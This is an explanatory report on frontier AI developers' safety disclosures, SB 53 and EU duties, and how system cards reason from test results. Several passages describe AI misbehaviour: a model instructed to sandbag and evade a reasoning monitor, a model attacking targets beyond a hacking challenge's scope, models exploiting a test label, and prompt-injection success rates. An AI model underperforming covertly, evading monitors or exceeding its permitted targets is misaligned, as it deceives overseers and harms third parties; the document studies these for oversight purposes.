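# Voluntary safety disclosures by frontier AI developers, and whether they can replace legal transparency requirements

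## What do frontier AI developers publish about safety, and how much of it is still voluntary?

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Since 2023 they have published a growing number of documents about the dangers of their models, covering what a new model can do, how the company tested it, and what would lead the company to hold it back. For most of that time no law required them to do so. The European Union has imposed some duties since August 2025, and California since January 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law.

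California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial online copy). The law's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

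### What outsiders cannot find out

Outsiders can learn little about a released model beyond how it responds to their questions. Only the developer can test it with its safeguards switched off, read the records of how customers misuse it, or know whether somebody has tried to steal its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces, and in effect the model itself). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, acknowledges that the companies also have much of the expertise needed to interpret this information.

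Some models never reach the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then among its strongest, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company called the new model "Model 2" and had no plan to release it, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Because the model was not in any Anthropic product, outside testers could not have found it by probing those products.

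Outsiders have trouble working out which companies California's SB 53 covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, relied on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS inferred that the law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That is very probably too few, since developers seldom publish their training compute and Anthropic has also published a document to comply with the law. California's legislators seem to have anticipated the problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology, when it proposes new definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could check who falls under them.

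### The documents

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its capabilities, testing and safeguards. Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report". Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes a single model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. The card is one of the few places where a reader can learn what the public version could do without its extra restrictions.

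A safety framework is a standing policy that also applies to models the developer has not built yet. It names the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and says what the developer will do if it finds them. A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 has been in effect since July 8. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability meant to trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, sets one at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published frameworks.

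Periodic risk reports are newer than system cards. A system card accompanies a model's release, whereas a risk report comes out on a schedule and covers the company's systems together, including unreleased ones. In its first, issued in February 2026, Anthropic assessed how far its systems pose catastrophic risk, given their capabilities and the company's measures to contain them. It publishes one every three to six months. In the 186-page August edition, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed these reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and hoped other companies would copy them, but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected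 little and was pleased by how much the company shared that it "did not have to disclose", provided that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

Companies sometimes publish incident reports voluntarily, and Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk estimate in August. SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. No current example is public because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary with the details anonymized and aggregated.

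Developers publish the last kind of document, the compliance framework, to satisfy a transparency law. It can look much like a safety framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to ten matters, including thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for this purpose in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. A developer can also use a new model's system card to publish the facts about the model that SB 53 requires.

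### From model cards to statutes

The earliest forerunner of these documents was the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, published by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, proposed that a short sheet accompany every trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. The main worry was that a system might work well on average but badly for some groups, rather than that it might cause a catastrophe. In March 2023, OpenAI expanded the form considerably with its GPT-4 system card, which discussed help with weapons and other dangerous uses. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models before release and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations.

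Those commitments included little about what a company should do after a bad test result. Anthropic published the first policy on that question, the original Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023, building on an idea METR had introduced earlier that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so, which left eight of the twenty yet to publish.

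The EU's legal duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, took effect in January 2026. In the act's findings, the California Legislature credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry best practice, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The act therefore made an existing practice compulsory for the biggest companies. CSIS sees the same pattern across the American states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that passed were modest and mirrored what industry already did.

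### Three senses of "voluntary"

Calling these disclosures voluntary can mean that a company chooses whether to publish anything, that it chooses what to include, or that it can ignore a published promise without legal consequence (apart from general laws against deceiving customers and investors). Before 2025, all three were true, so there was little need to distinguish them. Now a company's disclosures can be voluntary in some of these senses but not others.

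A large frontier developer in California must now publish a framework, as well as a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model. It still has a great deal of discretion over the contents. The law sets the topics, but the company decides where its thresholds lie and how to test for them, and it only has to summarize the results. It may also redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

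SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, which turns a corporate promise into a legal obligation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* treats this change as central to the act. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so it is bound only by the current version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper opposing a federal copy of the law, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this objection, since it requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

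If a company has both a compliance framework and a voluntary one, and its legal obligation covers only the compliance framework, it can leave its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one and drop them as freely as before. It is unclear whether the law is that narrow. In AGORA's copy, a "frontier AI framework" means any documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a court could decide that this includes a voluntary safety framework.

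SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For models it uses only internally, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Anthropic's public account of Model 2 was therefore fully voluntary, even though the company was by then subject to the most developed disclosure law in the United States.

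SB 53 requires less of smaller companies. A developer that passes 10^26 operations but not $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a few basic facts with each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish a framework or a risk assessment. For models below 10^26 operations, SB 53 requires no safety disclosures, though the Legislature encourages developers to report incidents. The Legislature also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks too.

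The European Union sets a lower threshold, at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS does not list publishing a safety framework among the duties in the act itself. That measure is in the Code of Practice, a detailed set of measures that companies choose whether to sign, so publishing their assessments remains partly voluntary.

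Under these laws, a developer that does no business in California or the EU has all three freedoms. G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea have published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments. Other US states are slowly adding requirements. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field. Connecticut requires only whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risk. Utah has no comparable law. A bill there would have made large developers publish safety plans, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

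At the federal level, disclosure remains entirely voluntary. In June 2026 the administration set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements inform officials rather than the public. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam also lists among the administration's industry-led safeguards, is voluntary as well. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would create mandatory duties for developers above 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a sponsor's outline of November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade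 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had still passed no comprehensive law at the start of December, when Keith (2026) covered a Washington debate on the subject in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### Disclosure and the duty to be safe

A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish or report information, while a duty to be safe would oblige it to meet some level of safety. SB 53 consists almost entirely of transparency requirements. Suppose a large developer sets its threshold for biological weapons far too high, tests a new model honestly, finds it under the threshold, publishes an accurate summary and releases the model. The model then helps someone cause a disaster. The company might be liable under ordinary negligence law, but it has followed its framework and told the truth, so it is hard to see which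 provision of SB 53 it has broken. The Legislature knew this, and its stated intent was to create more transparency. It added that collective safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which the act does not require.

The omission was deliberate. SB 53 is the pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) records the criticism that this requirement was technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives a more general reason for starting with disclosure, which is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The EU has gone somewhat further by requiring developers to mitigate the risks they find as well as describe them, though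 CSIS notes that the act words this duty broadly and leaves the specifics to the voluntary code.

In the United States, rules on developers' conduct are still mostly proposals. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On November 18, California published recommendations for further legislation, which include safety and security standards for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

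## How does a system card get from test results to a safety conclusion?

A developer uses a system card to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The developer identifies a harm it fears, defines the level of ability at which a model could cause that harm, and tests whether the new model has reached that level. It then decides what safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. The steps before and after testing rely heavily on judgement, and outsiders can check some of those judgements far more easily than others.

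### From a feared harm to a release decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the harms the company fears. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Readers can question whether that list is complete. In biology, OpenAI developed three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, but showed them only to selected outside parties because the details might help someone carry one out.

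The capability threshold restates the feared harm as a claim about what the model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help. Anyone can read the wording and compare it with earlier versions, but a word like "meaningful" leaves the company a lot of room to decide when a model has reached the threshold.

Developers can't safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they test related skills instead. In one of its newer evaluations, OpenAI used unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of various mammals, and had its models predict the measurements it had held back. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands in for. Readers can judge whether the task is a good substitute, but they can't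 rerun the test because the data is unpublished. OpenAI chose unpublished data so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

The score also depends on elicitation, or how fully a test draws out what the model can do. A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so OpenAI runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. On other tests, it counts every refusal as a correct answer, which can change the conclusion. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI published both figures. Readers can't tell from them how much better the model might have done with other prompts, tools or further training, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound.

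The model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it sandbagged in its real capability tests. But a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, which readers have to take partly on trust.

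Suppose that any model with a dangerous ability would score at least *T* on some test. A score below *T* then rules the ability out, provided the testers got the model to perform near its best. A score of *T* or higher leaves the question open, because the test is easier than the real task and a model could pass it without having the ability. To show that a model has the ability, a developer needs it to do the dangerous task itself, or something very close to it. This is feasible for hacking, where a company can have the model attack the company's own copy of a browser, but not for biological weapons.

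If a model may be dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. Some of that strength can be measured. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated how often malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads would succeed within 15 attempts. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the public account of Astra's safeguards is a summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers.

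Developers usually describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, breaks its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its threat modelling is sufficient. This format is helpful because a critic can say exactly which claim is wrong, but it gives them no way to work out how much risk the claims imply together.

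The company then decides for itself whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, one Anthropic team ran the evaluations for that model's February release, another criticized them, and the findings went to a Responsible Scaling Officer before the chief executive decided. Outsiders see the decision, but must trust that the reviewers were free to object and that the company considered their objections.

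### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for the synthesis of existing weapons and CB-2 for the synthesis of novel ones. In the model's system card, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-1 finding needs little new evidence. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's July system card, thezvi thought it sensible that Anthropic treated the model as past every threshold it had treated earlier models as passing. If Anthropic is wrong, the main drawback is that it has applied safeguards the model did not need.

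In the card's executive summary, Anthropic supports the CB-2 finding, the one that has to reassure people, by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's set of evaluations. It also did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. The summary gives no scores for the weapons tests. The conclusion depends on two premises, that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 and that Opus 5.5 is not much more capable, and it is no more secure than the weaker of them.

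The earlier Opus 5 card gives examples of such weaknesses. According to thezvi, Anthropic described Opus 5 as wasting effort on checking its own work and misjudging the size of tasks, so that it over-engineered its answers. On virology, however, it looked marginally better than Mythos 5. The weaknesses are faults in how a model works rather than gaps in what it knows. They may well be serious obstacles to designing a new weapon, but deciding how serious takes a good deal of judgement, and a developer might remove them fairly quickly.

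Anthropic has relied on comparisons with its existing models in several recent system cards. In May, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, and in July it found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This method is reasonable because a new model probably adds little danger if the public can already use a similar one behind similar safeguards. But the comparison shows only that the new model is no worse than the old one. If the company was wrong about the old model, it will be wrong about the new one too. A series of modest improvements can also eventually carry a model over a threshold, even if no single comparison looks alarming.

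The conclusion also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of changes in companies' documents, CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy instead requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. This looks like more than the clarification Anthropic calls it, because a model with the weaknesses just described might help an expert team considerably while falling well short of replacing the experts. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 closely fits the newer wording but may not have been enough under the older one.

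Anthropic ran its own evaluations and also used outside testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among them. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks over 10 business days of access. It stated that it was not verifying compliance with any particular threshold. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against the finding on weapons.

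Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Researchers whose legitimate work they restrict can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). These safeguards make the CB-2 finding somewhat less important because they would also hinder someone seeking a novel weapon, but it is unclear whether they would stop a well-funded team of experts.

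### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI argued that Astra had a dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. By the time it published the system card on September 3, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

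Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels, in many hardened, or strongly protected, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

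OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security company, ran the main tests. OpenAI reported most of the results in the card, and the ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | Run by | Task | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 100% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 42.4% |
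| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, with four attempts at each | 99.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.7%) |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Exploit software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 (Sol: 1 of 22) |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 (Sol: 34 of 226) |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Complete long offensive operations | 9 of 10 at least once (Sol: 6 of 10) |
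| Atomic Challenges | Irregular | Exploit flaws, attack networks and evade detection | 20 of 22 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative than it looks because the flaws are public and OpenAI thinks Astra may have seen some of them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but broke in using a different one that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

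Two trials supervised by OpenAI's own experts came closest to matching its definition. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. They could step in for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra adapted the attack to that release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from limited access to the machine.

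Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found serious zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The evidence is narrower than the definition. OpenAI's experts demonstrated successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, whereas the definition refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels", and OpenAI quantifies neither phrase. The company appropriately wrote that it "believes" Astra meets the threshold. This was a cautious judgement that went beyond what OpenAI had measured, and a mistake would mostly harm OpenAI and customers who can't use features they need. Readers can't inspect the successful attacks, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws.

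OpenAI released the model despite its Critical designation, but with restrictions. Android Central reported that the released model handles defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI has blocked exploit creation for now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give a group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity work first and to widen defensive access later.

Restrictions on customers do less to prevent the model itself from attacking something without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so the institute could not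 say how far these results would apply to real systems. OpenAI included all this in the card and still judged its safeguards sufficient. That judgment may be correct, but the card contains no calculation that would let a reader derive it.

### When a test can no longer rule anything out

A test is saturated when models score so high that the results can't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one. The developer can no longer use the test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. The developer has to assume the ability is present, find a harder test, or rely on some other kind of evidence.

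OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, as a precaution, for the help it might give novices. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI thought two of the four might be saturated. It added that laboratory studies with real people might later change its conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired two tests it had used for the High threshold because models had saturated both.

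OpenAI used three new tests and one existing one for its Critical threshold in biology, which covers helping experts create novel threats. Astra did not cross the threshold in any of the four.

| Prediction task | Indicative threshold | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells used in gene therapy will package successfully | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
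| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The thresholds for these numbers are matters of opinion rather than measurement. OpenAI says that setting them for the three new tests was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. This is still better than asking experts for their impressions after the scores are in, if OpenAI fixed the thresholds beforehand. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to revise them.

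Harder tests can also fail in other ways. One test, which OpenAI has now retired, gave models groups of five proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one protein in each group would bind. Models were not supposed to know this, but some unfinished versions of the model worked it out from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". Astra scored 0.0% on this test and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, but these scores are not a sound basis for concluding that Astra is worse at biology.

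Anthropic ran out of tests for autonomous AI research earlier in the year. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post on Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task in which the model produced a 427-fold speedup using an experimental set of tools. The task's threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the post, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions to conclude that the model was below the autonomy threshold. The post also credits Anthropic with being open about entering a "gray zone".

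Asking the staff is useful because they use the model every day on the work in question and may notice failures that benchmarks would miss. But 16 people is a small sample, they work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not get the right answer on the next big one. When Opus 5 came out in July, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

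For Opus 5.5, Anthropic instead cited its internal measures, which did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. This approach is more promising because a company's rate of progress has no maximum score. However, only Anthropic can measure this, and someone has to decide how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

### Do the newer cards answer an older criticism?

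In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, published the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their test results, which often looked strong, were evidence of safety, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. He also thought the companies' tests drew out too little of what their models could do, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much the tests missed.

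OpenAI's card for Astra explains much of the reasoning from its test results to its safety conclusion. In biology, OpenAI gives the score that would count against the model, explains where that figure came from, and shows how refusals affect the result. It tested a helpful-only version against the Critical threshold. When the scores look alarming, it mostly draws the alarming conclusion. But the link between a score and a real danger is still weak. On the protein-mutation task, for example, another group of experts might have set the threshold at 0.40 instead of 0.60, and Astra would have reached it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't show that the lower threshold would have been wrong.

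Stein-Perlman's criticism applies more strongly to the CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's stated reason in the executive summary is that the model's failures limit its usefulness as a substitute for experts. But Anthropic does not say there what result would have led it to declare that the model had reached CB-2, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether Opus 5.5 is far below the threshold or just under it.

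## How complete and comparable are the disclosures?

Like Anthropic, other developers don't state what result would have changed their conclusions. Researchers checked three system cards from spring 2025 against a list of what a reader needs to know, and none of the three included this information. Other researchers have scored whole companies on openness or safety, but their rankings conflict. xAI is near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of two others.

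A disclosure is complete if the developer reports what a reader needs to judge a result. Two disclosures are comparable if a reader can use them to tell which model is more dangerous, or which company is more careful. Two complete disclosures may still not be comparable, because the developers may have run their tests in different ways.

### What three system cards left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score.

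| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, how the graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the prompts and tools |
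| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, the margin of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or another comparison if a human one makes no sense |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, any disagreement about it |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. The developer should describe the people who mark the answers or, if a model marks them, the model. Tests with and without a human baseline also have separate criteria. Counting each pair once leaves 23 criteria.

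McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to assess how a developer reports a test, not the test itself or the conclusion the developer draws from it. A developer could therefore meet most of the criteria by thoroughly describing a useless test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so the study measured their usual reporting practices rather than their compliance. For most of the benchmarks, two analysts separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The three researchers then settled disagreements together, occasionally by majority vote, and invited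 the companies to object.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test. For eight of those 16, a report met it fully. No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly.

The figure of 16 combines the best passages of all three reports, so it overstates how complete any one of them is. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best total for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

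Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven unmet criteria. The developers gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic, for example, reported a score on 33 questions of its own about biological weapons and the steps in making them. A reader can't tell whether those questions required the model to recall facts or to plan, and planning would be considerably more worrying.

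Developers have some good reasons to withhold sample questions and details of elicitation. A sample question could help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models, and details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest blanking out the name of the pathogen, publishing only one question, and giving the full details of elicitation to an independent party that can vouch for them publicly. Developers have less excuse for not saying which results would count as contrary evidence. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Reed and colleagues ask only for a provisional set of worrying results.

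Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small but important omission. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, the expanded chart would probably worry readers more than the original.

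These findings are well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of a 2026 system card. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gives thresholds for its biology tests and shows how refusals affect some of the scores. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But they deliberately chose companies that were already ahead of the rest. Some other developers had published no report on their main model, or too little about biology for a useful comparison.

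### How an answer format hid a gain in ability

All three companies reported scores on some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio is a biosecurity organization. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models had rapidly saturated most of the publicly described multiple-choice biology tests, but not this one. It was therefore one of the few that could still show whether a new model had improved.

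OpenAI used a version in which the model chooses one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 got the same score. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers.

| Answer format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Find all the correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 percentage points |

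A model needs only to recognize the best option to choose one answer, but it has to judge every option to find all the correct answers. Guessing is also less likely to succeed in the second format. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time if there is one answer to choose, but only about 3% of the time if any combination could be correct, because there are 31 possible answers.

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology, but in the harder format o3 answered about a quarter more questions correctly. Developers will find no improvement if their test can't detect one, which is a serious problem for the argument, common in recent system cards, that a new model is acceptable because it is not much more capable than the last one.

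The format may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI ran the first comparison, using an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the second. Reed and colleagues say only that the identical scores could mean the easier format had reached its ceiling. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, and they don't explain why both models stopped there. But SecureBio's comparison is strong evidence that o3 had improved, whatever the reason the improvement didn't show up in OpenAI's version.

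OpenAI stated that it had used the one-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. However, OpenAI did not warn readers how the format might affect the result. It did explain this clearly for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had made harder by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

### Has disclosure become worse?

The longest-running measure of AI companies' openness suggests that they have recently become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. The average score rose sharply in the index's second edition and fell back in the third.

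| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
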